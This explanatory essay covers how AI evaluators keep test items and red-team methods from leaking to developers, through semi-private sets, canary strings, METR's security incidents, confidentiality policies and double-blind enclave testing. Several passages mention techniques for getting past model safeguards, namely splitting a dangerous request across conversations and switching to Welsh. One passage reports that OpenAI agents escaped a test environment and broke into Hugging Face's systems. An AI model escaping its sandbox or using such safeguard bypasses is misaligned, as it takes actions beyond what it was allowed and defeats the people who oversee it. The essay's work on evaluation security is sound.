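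### ARC-AGI and semi-private tests

Since test owners can't be sure that a developer has deleted their questions, some prepare for the questions to leak gradually. The best-known example is ARC-AGI, a series of tests of how well a system works out unfamiliar rules. In the first two versions, a model receives a puzzle and returns a grid of answers, while in the third it plays small interactive games.

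The nonprofit that runs the tests, ARC Prize, publishes some tasks and divides the rest into a "semi-private" set and a fully private set. It lets only a few trusted parties see the fully private set. Entrants in its 2025 competition had to run their systems on that set without internet access. ARC Prize noted that this ruled out models that work through an API, such as GPT and Claude. It tests those models on the semi-private set. In ARC-AGI-2, each of the two sets has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

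ARC Prize requires a zero data retention agreement from every provider whose model it tests. It calls the test tasks "semi-private" because they may still leak to a limited extent over time. It leaves web search off because a model's searches could expose the tasks online. It tests only some of the models that people propose, partly to limit exposure. If it concludes that someone has targeted the hidden tasks, it can withdraw the results, announce the withdrawal and ban the offender.

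This policy soon conflicted with Anthropic's retention rule. In June 2026, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that ARC Prize had declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because the 30-day rule would have covered its questions. The foundation offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The refusal protected the test but deprived the public of an independent result on a leading model at its release. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities would find it harder to refuse, because it most needs to test the most capable models.

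ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so scores on them may partly reflect memorisation. If the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. The foundation accepts a new score from an outside submission to ARC-AGI-2 only if its public and semi-private scores are within three percentage points of each other.

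This check can miss a moderate leak. Suppose 12 of the 120 semi-private tasks leak and a model's chance of solving each one rises by 0.4. Its score goes up by 0.1 × 0.4, or four percentage points. The standard error of a score near 50% on 120 tasks is about 4.6 points, so nobody could confidently distinguish the leak from luck. The gap can also narrow without a leak. Once a model solves nearly all the public tasks, its public score has little room to rise, so any real improvement on the hidden tasks narrows the gap.

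### Fresh items and retirement

The other defence is to replace the questions. ARC Prize releases a new version of its test roughly once a year, so that the most important comparisons use tasks with little exposure. Small risks add up if an evaluator keeps reusing the same items. If each run had an independent 2% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 30 runs would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Nobody knows the true figure for any developer, but because the risk grows with each run, a test owner might retire items even without evidence of a leak.

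Evaluators can also slow the exposure of their tasks. The AI Security Institute uses one set of tasks to find the best way of prompting a model and another to score it, so that the institute doesn't overestimate the model's abilities. The same split could limit leaks if staff did all their debugging with tasks they are willing to expose and sent the scored tasks only once, in the final run.

Replacing items makes it harder to compare models over time, because a lower score may only mean that the new items are harder. An evaluator can run both versions of the test on a few models to measure the difference in difficulty, though this exposes the new items to more developers. Experts also need time to write good replacements, especially for tests that involve long tasks.

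Writing new test questions does not stop a developer from training on a format it already knows. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and says the company may have trained it on similar puzzles. This would not require access to the actual tasks, and there is no evidence that Anthropic had them. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with the models Fable 5 and Kimi K3. That result is consistent with an advantage specific to ARC-AGI-3, but the two tests may measure different skills.

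### Marker strings

Canary strings, also called marker strings, let a developer filter test files out of its training data without seeing the questions. The EU Code gives "respecting canary strings" as one example of how a developer can show that it has kept test data out of training.

Marker strings can also reveal a leak. If the string is long and random, a model that can complete it from its first few characters has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. A model that fails this test may still have seen the questions in a copy without the marker.

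Marker strings work well for files on the web but less well for prompts. If an evaluator marks its files but leaves the string out of its prompts, the copies in the developer's logs are unprotected. If it includes the string, anyone with access to the logs can find the whole test with one search, and a model that had learned what such strings mean could recognise that it was being tested. It would be simpler for the developer to exclude from training everything sent from the evaluator's account. This requires no marker in the text but depends on the developer keeping its word.

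### METR's two security incidents

The evaluator's own systems hold the test in its most complete form, together with confidential material from several developers. In August 2026, METR (2026) published an account of two security incidents from earlier that year. It sorts its data into four categories and puts information barriers, which limit access to the people who need it, around the last two:

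| Category | Data | Access keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Results and transcripts that METR has released | None listed |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models | Keys to public models |
| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, and hidden chains of thought | Keys to private models, hidden chains of thought or models without their usual safeguards |
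| 4. Highly sensitive information | Model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | None listed |

The first incident began in March with a researcher who had no access to the two sensitive categories. The researcher was running AI agents on a personal Amazon cloud server, which also held a key to METR's account for public models. The server was deliberately open to the internet behind a Google login. But AI had written much of the application's code, and a flaw in it silently turned the login off, so anyone could get in for several days.

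METR suspects that the attacker was searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker asked one of the agents for its key, then installed a separate login credential to come back later. Over three weeks, the attacker used the stolen key to run public models, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

METR was slow to notice the traffic because its staff were used to large test runs and to odd, often meaningless error messages from unreleased models. Its usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests the developer had rejected for exceeding the rate limit. The credits were free, so no bill arrived, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on such a key. Once staff realised that the traffic didn't come from an evaluation, they traced it to the server, cut off the researcher's access, replaced the keys and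 told the developer. A security consultancy, Calif, checked METR's findings and made its own assessment. METR found no sign that the attacker had taken anything beyond the one key.

The second incident was a sustained campaign in early May. After a tip-off, METR saw attackers probing its public systems, using AI agents for much of the work. The attackers tried stolen passwords, scanned new services and sent staff deceptive messages. They seemed to want money and may also have been looking for access to advanced models.

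Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer. The queries were supposed to return only public data, but a bug made unpublished evaluation results accessible. The database was meant to hold nothing more sensitive than category 2 data, but someone had put some category 3 data in it by mistake.

An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it, and METR took the service offline and paid a reward. The attackers had briefly interacted with the same service, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the bug or obtained any non-public data. METR considers it highly unlikely that they reached the sensitive transcripts, which would have required exploiting the bug, identifying the right files and downloading them without triggering an error message.

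METR had first responded to the campaign by shutting down nearly all its public services, including the faulty one. It restored that service a few days later without noticing the bug, but the attackers did not try it again. METR has since moved its public applications to an environment separate from its internal systems, so a similar mistake should no longer expose internal data. It has also hired a head of security, expanded its logging and made its access keys expire sooner.

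### What the incidents mean for stored tests

METR's categories sort information mainly by how sensitive it is to developers. A transcript from a public model falls into category 2 even if the task in it is new and unpublished. METR describes the scheme as simplified and may protect its tasks in other ways, but an evaluator that used these categories alone would leave its own secrets in the less protected half of the scheme. A transcript normally contains the full task, so an evaluator that wants to keep a task secret has to protect every transcript that includes it, whichever model was tested.

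The May incident also shows that it is risky to assume a database contains only what it should. METR had the right rule, but one set of results was stored in the wrong place. Compliance would depend less on staff remembering the rule if each transcript were labelled when the test produced it and software rejected any transcript that didn't belong in a given database.

If an evaluator's account stores test material with the developer, someone who steals the account's API key could take that material as well as use up the credits. Files uploaded to OpenAI stay there until the customer deletes them, and a thief whose key has the right permissions may be able to download them. Deleting uploads after each run would leave less for a thief or the developer's own staff to find.

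## Leaks through conversation, friendships and job changes

Deleting uploads and replacing access keys doesn't erase what an evaluator's staff remember. Anyone who has worked on a test can describe it to a friend, a partner or a new employer in a conversation that isn't logged.

A test method is much easier to pass on in conversation than a set of 200 test questions, because one sentence may be enough to describe it. Suppose a tester mentions that a model's safeguards fail whenever someone spreads a dangerous request over several conversations. An engineer who hears this knows what to block, even if the evaluator's held-out questions are still secret.

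### How social ties carry a method

A leak of this kind can happen without bad intent. A red-teamer might complain to a friend that the model kept refusing until she switched to Welsh. If the friend works on that model's safeguards, he can't easily forget the remark, and acting on it would probably seem right to him because it would protect users. The developer might then block dangerous requests in Welsh without fixing the underlying weakness, and the evaluator would see a better score without knowing why.

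The same remark could reach the developer through a mutual friend, who has probably signed no confidentiality agreement and may not know which details matter. Partners and housemates learn a good deal without being told, because they overhear calls, glimpse screens and notice when someone works through a weekend. If one of them works for an evaluator and the other for a developer, both could keep all their promises and still know roughly when the other's big project began.

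People who share an office can pick up clues about red-team methods from whiteboards and lunch conversations. Conferences are harder to police because people go to them to talk about their methods. A speaker may describe a technique only in general terms, then get a question from someone who knows the field well enough to notice what the talk left out. Former colleagues often keep helping each other after one changes jobs. An engineer at an evaluator may send a broken tool to the person who wrote it, even if that person now works for a developer.

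There is little public evidence of how often such leaks happen in AI. OpenAI dismissed researchers over alleged leaks in 2024 and over alleged mishandling of information in 2026, but both disputes concerned information held by OpenAI, and neither shows a red-team method reaching a developer through a friendship. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because an evaluator would rarely notice such a leak, and the developer's staff might not realise that a useful idea had come from a confidential test. Better documented cases come from security tests at nuclear sites and airports, where government inspectors could interview staff and read their email.

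### Job moves

When people change jobs, they take what they know with them. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and said he would soon join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Josh Engels was also moving into independent safety research. Moves from developers to outside evaluators mainly put developers' secrets at risk, and they give evaluators people who know how developers work.

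A move from an evaluator to a developer would expose the evaluator's methods. Suppose a researcher spends two years writing cyberattack tests and then joins a developer's safeguards team. She keeps no files, but she still knows which attacks the evaluator favours, how it scores a partial success and what it has never thought of testing. Her new employer hired her for her experience with tests, and it is hard to separate her general skill from the evaluator's confidential methods. If she designs internal tests that resemble the evaluator's and the developer trains against them, the evaluator's results will become less reliable even though nobody has copied anything.

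Staff can spread a test method even when they move only temporarily. In early 2004 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, temporarily assigned screeners from Jackson, Mississippi, to airports in Hattiesburg and Meridian, where they saw undercover testers at work. According to AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing*, the screeners told their co-workers when they returned. By the time the testers went to Jackson, screeners there had heard the testers' race and gender, what weapons they carried and where they hid them. In response, TSA stopped scheduling tests at several nearby airports for roughly the same time.

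When an AI evaluator tries a new method on several developers in turn, staff at the first company may tell friends at the next about it. The evaluator could test all the developers within a few days, before word spreads, but it would need far more staff.

### Fragments, denials and silences

People can work out a secret by combining remarks that are harmless on their own. Suppose an engineer at an evaluator tells a friend that she is on call over a long weekend. She tells someone else that she has been reading about water treatment plants, and a colleague complains about buying Windows licences. Anyone who heard all three remarks could guess that the evaluator was about to run a long cyberattack test on a simulated industrial network.

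Staff who judge only whether each remark is confidential will make all of these remarks. It is safer to agree at the start of a project on what everyone will say about it, such as "I'm working on an evaluation", and to say nothing more.

METR warns its staff that a denial can give away information about their access to models, and the same is true of an evaluator's own methods. Suppose a developer's employee thinks there is a 30% chance that an evaluator attacks models in rare languages, and asks a friend who works there. If the evaluator does use rare languages, the friend always declines to answer. If it doesn't, he says "no" 80% of the time and declines the other 20%. After he declines, the probability becomes:

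0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.68

His refusal has more than doubled the employee's confidence. If he had declined every time, whatever the truth, that confidence would have stayed at 30%. But refusing to answer even when there is nothing to hide can seem cold between friends.

Other silences are harder to standardise. If a researcher who often posts about persuasion by chatbots suddenly stops, her followers may suspect that she is testing models for it. She could avoid this by also posting less between projects, but the public would lose some of her expertise.

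### The Y-12 security tests

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for American nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. Its guards practise defending the site against mock attacks. Before a test in June 2003, computer simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four scenarios. They won all four, which made the site manager suspicious.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two guards due to take part in the test had watched simulations of all four scenarios the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions or their directions to others. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. They also heard that, after the first scenario, word of the order of the remaining targets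 spread among lower-ranking guards. They concluded that the test results were tainted and unreliable.

The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that, as far back as the mid-1980s, managers had revealed in advance which building and wall the attackers would target, or whether they would create a diversion. According to some accounts, a guard would also follow the mock attackers while they toured the site to prepare, and so could learn about their plans without anyone leaking them.

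These older claims rest on testimony that the inspectors found credible but had no documents to support. Two employees of Wackenhut, the security contractor, denied passing on protected information. They said that Wackenhut trained its guards to defend the site's weakest points and that the tests concentrated on the same points. A colleague who didn't know this could have mistaken the training for a tip-off.

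AI evaluators could face the same ambiguity. If a developer strengthens a model's refusals about nerve agents just before a nerve agent test, the developer may have heard about the test or may only have been working on a well-known risk.

The evidence about June 2003 is stronger, partly because the result looked odd against an independent prediction. An AI evaluator could similarly write down the score it expects from a new model, based on earlier models and public tests, and investigate if the actual score is very different. A large difference wouldn't prove a leak, because the forecast may be wrong.

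Wackenhut's staff had also helped plan the tests in which they then served as defenders. The inspectors asked the department to reconsider this arrangement and add "firewalls", or information barriers, between the planners and the guards.

Y-12 had another leak nine years later. In August 2012, a month after a serious security breach, federal inspectors were about to give the guards a written test. The night before, one of them found a copy in the patrol vehicle of the official escorting him. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how it got there:

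1. The federal inspectors sent the test and its answers by encrypted email to "trusted agents", people with permission to see it, and asked whether the questions suited Y-12.
2. The company running the site forwarded it to a manager at the security contractor who was not a trusted agent.
3. The manager forwarded it to two officers. By the next day, one of them was describing it at a staff meeting as revised "job knowledge questions".
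4. That officer emailed it to the shift captains as a study aid. At least two of them passed it on, and a lieutenant made copies for the guards.

The contractor's staff all testified that they had not meant to cheat. The investigators doubted this, since the document's heading identified it as a test. The officer had also warned in his email against leaving copies lying around. He said he had only meant that the questions were for the guards' use.

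The contractor saw the test because federal officials at the site often lacked the detailed knowledge to check it. An AI evaluator is in a similar position when it needs a developer's engineer to confirm that a task runs properly. After the leak, the federal inspectors began using email that recipients could not forward, and in at least one case they checked test material in person. An AI evaluator could also show the engineer a practice task with the same technical requirements and withhold the scored task.

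### The airport warning

In April 2006, inspectors from the Department of Homeland Security began covert tests at 14 US airports. On 28 April, with 11 airports still to go, TSA emailed a "Notice of possible security test" to about 388 of its employees. The email explained that the testers would print a boarding pass, change the date, pass through the checkpoint and try to put a bag on the plane. It also described a woman whose identity card showed someone of a different race. The email named the wrong government agencies, but a screener could still have spotted the testers.

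The Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) traced the original warning to airline security representatives, not TSA. It reached TSA's communications office through the agency's security director in Minneapolis. The manager who received it at the communications office said he thought people from outside the government might be testing airports without permission.

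A senior TSA official recalled the email within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people read it, including four at airports still awaiting a test. TSA did not tell the recipients why it had recalled the email, or tell the inspectors that their method had leaked. Had the inspectors known, they could have changed their testers or techniques.

TSA denied that it had compromised the tests or intended a tip-off, and argued that airport police had spread the warning first. The inspector general's office replied that an agency worried about impostors would have alerted the FBI or other law enforcement, and TSA had not. This is a good reason to doubt TSA's explanation, although it doesn't show what the manager believed when he read the email. The office based its finding on what the message disclosed, not on improved results at later airports, so the effect on the tests is unknown.

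The inspectors continued to give each airport's federal security director advance notice, to avoid conflicts with airport operations. TSA's own covert testers also notify a few people immediately before a test, for the testers' safety, but don't tell managers and supervisors. An AI evaluator may likewise have to warn a developer's security team, which might otherwise block the evaluator's account for suspicious requests. The evaluator could give that team the account name and dates but not the subject of the test. It could also ask the developer to promise to report any leak it discovers, which TSA failed to do.

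### METR's confidentiality policy

METR has described its rules for preventing leaks through conversation as of February 2026, before that year's security incidents. METR assigns information to six confidentiality levels, from public to closed off even from most of its own staff. The levels cover access to unreleased models, as well as METR's funding, policy work and relationships with developers. Chat channels and documents carry a prefix for their level, so that staff don't have to remember how sensitive something is. Software stops staff from sharing a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

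METR also separates its projects. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can send it prompts or see its answers. They work in a secret copy of METR's code, which their colleagues cannot open.

Staff use a model's code name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and refer to its developer as, for example, the "playful-panda lab". They do this because a habit is easier to keep if it has no exceptions, and because someone else may be listening.

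METR's staff may use only public information when they comment on developers, and METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements outside official communications. One of its examples is a claim that no company has anything close to being able to do a particular task. Such a claim could reveal what unreleased models can't do if it comes from someone who may have tested them.

New METR staff practise keeping secrets in individual training sessions, where a colleague questions them as a curious outsider might. METR logs slips and near misses and reviews what went wrong. It also credits staff in front of their colleagues for handling secrets carefully. Recording near misses can expose a weak habit before it causes a leak. But METR's account gives no figures on how often slips occur, so outsiders can't judge how well the policy works.

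The strictest levels protect developers' information, while METR shares its own methods more widely among its staff. Wider sharing makes sense for material that METR plans to publish, and it lets more colleagues find mistakes.

An evaluator that wanted to keep a method from developers would have to apply the same precautions to its own secrets. It could give an unpublished scoring rule the highest confidentiality level and keep a list of who had seen it. In training, a colleague could play an old friend who now works for a developer and asks how the new test is going. The drawback is that fewer people could check the method before the evaluator relied on it.

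### Disclosure, recusal and waiting periods

A conflict of interest is a personal or financial tie that could bias someone's work or give them a reason to share what they know. For an evaluator's staff, examples include having a partner who works for a developer, owning shares in a developer, having recently worked for one, or applying for a job at one.

Evaluators can have staff disclose their personal and financial ties to developers. This doesn't stop a leak, but it lets a manager decide who should work on what. Friendship is harder to define than share ownership or shared housing. A rule that covered every friend would produce a very long list of private relationships, which the evaluator would also have to protect. A narrower rule, limited to housemates, close relatives, financial ties and talks about a job, would miss some close friendships but would be easier to follow honestly.

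Recusal means that a person with a conflict stays out of a test and can't open its files. Staff can't step aside from a test of a particular developer's model if a code name hides whose model it is, so someone who knows both the code names and the disclosed ties has to choose the team, ideally before the project starts. If colleagues know that Ana lives with a Google engineer and she disappears from the playful-panda channel mid-project, they can guess whose model it is.

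In a small field, recusal can leave an evaluator without the right experts. Suppose an evaluator has 20 testers, and each has a 20% chance of a disqualifying tie to any one developer. On average, 16 can test that developer's model. But if only three of the 20 are biologists, the chance that all three are available is 0.8³, or about 51%. The chance that a tester has no tie to any of four developers is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so on average only about eight testers could work on all four developers' models. These figures are invented and treat the ties as independent. Ties probably cluster, since people who have worked at one developer are likely to know staff at others.

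A waiting period, also called a cooling-off period, delays a person's move to a new employer or keeps them off certain work after they arrive. The right length depends on how long their knowledge stays useful. If an evaluator replaces its test items every year, someone who waits a year will know few current items. But a good method for inventing attacks may stay useful for much longer.

Someone also has to pay people while they wait to start a new job, and researchers may avoid an evaluator that restricts where they can work next. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop former employees from taking other work. An evaluator there would have to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements and the cooperation of the researcher's new employer.

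When someone leaves for a developer, the evaluator may find it easier to retire the test items that person knew best than to delay the move. It can also ask the developer to keep the new hire away from work related to its tests, though it will have trouble checking whether the developer does.

People who move from a developer to an evaluator raise a different concern, because they may end up judging their former colleagues' work. Keeping a new hire from Anthropic away from Anthropic's models for a year would avoid this, but the evaluator would lose their help on the models they know best. The evaluator could instead let them explain how such systems work, within their confidentiality obligations, while other staff score the model and write the conclusions.

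### The OpenAI dismissals

A public dispute over contact between a developer's staff and an evaluator began in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dispute concerns OpenAI's own information, not leaked test methods, and the two sides disagree about the reasons for the dismissals.

In July, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, examine its internal records of the incident. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

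Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. He said that talking to METR was his job. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had received that access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

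On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied giving a news outlet information about how hard the company's Astra model was to monitor, and feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's work. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

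OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes a company statement describing "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

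OpenAI did not publicly specify the violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to contact with METR. According to NPR, OpenAI says the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator, which seems to leave open whether that work played some part. METR declined to comment.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what the two had leaked. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner maintained that the discussions in question were within normal practice at the company.

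In the 2026 dismissals, OpenAI either enforced the kind of confidentiality rules that evaluators also impose on their own staff, as it claims, or punished conversations that an external investigation depended on, as the researchers' account suggests. Either way, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may become more reluctant to help evaluators. Less help could make tests worse, as it did in ARC's early audit, when Anthropic's staff knew too little about the audit to help ARC find more.

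A developer and an evaluator could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in writing on what a contact person may share and keeping their exchanges in a channel that both organisations can review. This would protect the contact person from vague accusations and the developer from unnoticed leaks. But the channel would also give the developer a permanent record of the evaluator's questions, which it could use to work out part of the test method.

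## Double-blind evaluation in secure hardware

Confidentiality rules limit what people say about a test, but the developer's computers still receive every prompt an evaluator sends. Under zero data retention, the developer only promises not to keep those prompts. A secure enclave protects them technically, because even the machine's operator cannot read its memory. The developer puts its model in the enclave and the evaluator puts its test there, so neither has to reveal its secrets to the other.

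In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that it had tried this with one of its commercial models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The pilot hid less than a double-blind medical trial, in which neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the real treatment. The evaluators knew whose model they were testing, and Google knew who was testing it.

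### How an enclave hides data

A computer can store a file encrypted, but it normally has to decrypt the file to work on it. The decrypted data then sits in memory, where whoever controls the operating system can copy it. A cloud company controls the software underneath its customers' programs, so it could in principle read all the data those programs process.

In an enclave, the processor encrypts data on its way into memory and decrypts it on the way back. It creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops. No software can read that key, including the cloud company's, so an operator who copied the memory would get only encrypted data. Intel's version, TDX, and AMD's, SEV-SNP, can both protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others.

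Language models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support this kind of protection. The GPU starts in a protected mode, and an encrypted link connects it to the processor.

Encryption stops the operator from reading the data, but the operator could still run a different program from the one everyone agreed on. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on Google's pilot, describes how the two sides can check for this.

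### How each side checks the software

The check relies on attestation, a signed report from the hardware that shows which software an enclave is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The report contains hashes of the software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the original changes. Each layer of software measures the next one before handing over control. In simplified form, with H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data:

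- m₁ = H(firmware)
- m₂ = H(m₁ ‖ operating system)
- m₃ = H(m₂ ‖ application)

The last fingerprint, m₃, depends on all three layers, so tampering with the operating system would change it even if the application stayed the same.

A fingerprint identifies the program the enclave is running but does not show what the program does. Reproducible builds let an evaluator check this. A build turns human-readable source code into the program that a machine runs. If a build is reproducible, everyone who starts from the same source code gets an identical program with an identical fingerprint. An evaluator can therefore read the public source code, build the program and compare its fingerprint with the one in the report, or have someone it trusts do this. Because all honest builders get the same fingerprint, a single builder can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

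Suppose an evaluator wants to send 100 secret questions to an enclave. It first sends a random number, which the enclave includes in its signed report so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also contains a public encryption key that the enclave created when it started. The evaluator checks the signature, the random number and the fingerprints. If everything matches, it sends the questions over a connection secured with the enclave's key. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights.

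The agreed software must not leak data either. If it allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in after the check and change the code. Software for enclaves therefore leaves out support for remote login, keyboards and screens, and restricts outgoing messages.

Users still have to trust Intel or AMD for the lowest layers of code, which are closed source. Trask and colleagues consider this risk limited because every customer's chips run the same code, so a cloud company can't use it to target one customer. They think the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat an enclave.

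### Code that neither side wants to show

The simplest use of an enclave between two parties is solving the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing what they own. They agree on a short open-source program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each person checks that the enclave is running this program and then sends their net worth.

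An AI test is harder because parts of the program are secret too. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, would reveal the model's architecture, and the evaluator's code may reveal how it scores answers. Neither side wants code it hasn't read to have access to its secrets.

Trask and colleagues address this by checking the small operations that make up the code. Inference code consists largely of standard functions from open-source libraries such as PyTorch, which perform operations such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. These functions are public, though the way a developer combines them may be a trade secret. The developer can black out the sensitive parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that those parts use only functions on an allow-list. The list excludes any function that sends data over a network or saves it somewhere from which it could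 leave the enclave. The evaluator reads the visible code and gets a signed confirmation that the hidden code uses only allowed functions. Hidden code could then multiply numbers derived from the evaluator's question by the model's weights, but it could not send the question to the developer.

The evaluator can hide some of its own code in the same way, but this creates a different danger. The evaluator receives the results, so a hidden scoring function that could read the weights might leak some of them in the score. The allow-list for the evaluator's code therefore has to exclude functions that would reveal the model.

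An allow-list restricts which operations the hidden code can use, but not what it does with them, so the code could still use ordinary arithmetic to encode a secret number in the last digits of a score. A careful developer would also fix the format of the result in advance, for example as a whole-number percentage, and keep hidden scoring code away from the weights.

### The seven steps

Trask and colleagues use PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, to manage the exchange:

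1. The developer gathers the model's weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its test items and evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts a GPU enclave, usually at a cloud company, and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software and check it.
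4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a fake version of its model or test for the other to practise on. They can skip this step if the model uses a standard interface.
5. Both upload their secret material and their code, with any redactions.
6. Each receives the other's redacted code, with confirmation that the hidden parts use only permitted functions. Each then reviews the code and approves or rejects it.
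7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose. The enclave then shuts down.

The fourth step matters most to an evaluator that wants to hide its method. An engineer can debug the connection with invented questions, so the developer's staff never need to see a real one. But invented questions that closely resemble the real ones would still reveal the test's format and perhaps its subject.

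### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined first tried the approach in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They used public material in place of real secrets, with GPT-2, an old language model, standing in for Anthropic's models and five rows of the CAMEL-bio biology dataset standing in for AISI's questions.

With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even though the test was just five questions that nobody needed to protect. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and return the results. People accounted for the rest, about 96% of the time.

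In the 2026 pilot, which used real secrets, Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights it does not publish. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested the model first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark of how safely models respond to hazardous requests. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. AVERI used a reserve set that no model had processed, which covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers had written these prompts under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even within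 the groups that designed the benchmark. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's institute used private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

The test ran in Google's cloud on one 80-gigabyte H100 GPU attached to an Intel processor with TDX. Trask and colleagues report no scores for Gemini, so the paper shows that the procedure can work but not how safely the model responded.

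| | 2024 proof of concept | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, proprietary |
| Test | Five rows of a biology dataset | Unused AILuminate prompts; Singapore's private prompts |
| Owner of the cloud | Microsoft, which was neither developer nor evaluator | Google, which was also the developer |
| Code review | Both sides approved all the code, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture | AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code |

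The later pilot was much more realistic, but the evaluator had to trust the developer more than in 2024. Google owned the model, the cloud and some code that nobody outside the company could read.

### How far the secrecy claim holds

OpenMined states that Google DeepMind could not see the evaluators' prompts or the model's responses. Trask and colleagues disclose several gaps in the proof.

The most serious problem is that some of the code was not inspected. The allow-list works only if the hidden code uses open-source functions, and Gemini's inference code also relied on proprietary ones. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering for this project, so nobody could inspect or allow-list all the code. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. But the uninspected code was part of the system that processed AVERI's prompts, so AVERI had to trust that it could not leak them.

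AVERI also couldn't fully check the operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected fingerprints, so an evaluator can confirm that the enclave is running the published version. Outsiders have also validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so an outsider who compiles the same source code gets a different fingerprint.

In the pilot, Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the confirmation that Google couldn't see the test came partly from Google. In the ideal procedure, the evaluator checks the chip manufacturer's signature itself, without relying on anyone else's verification.

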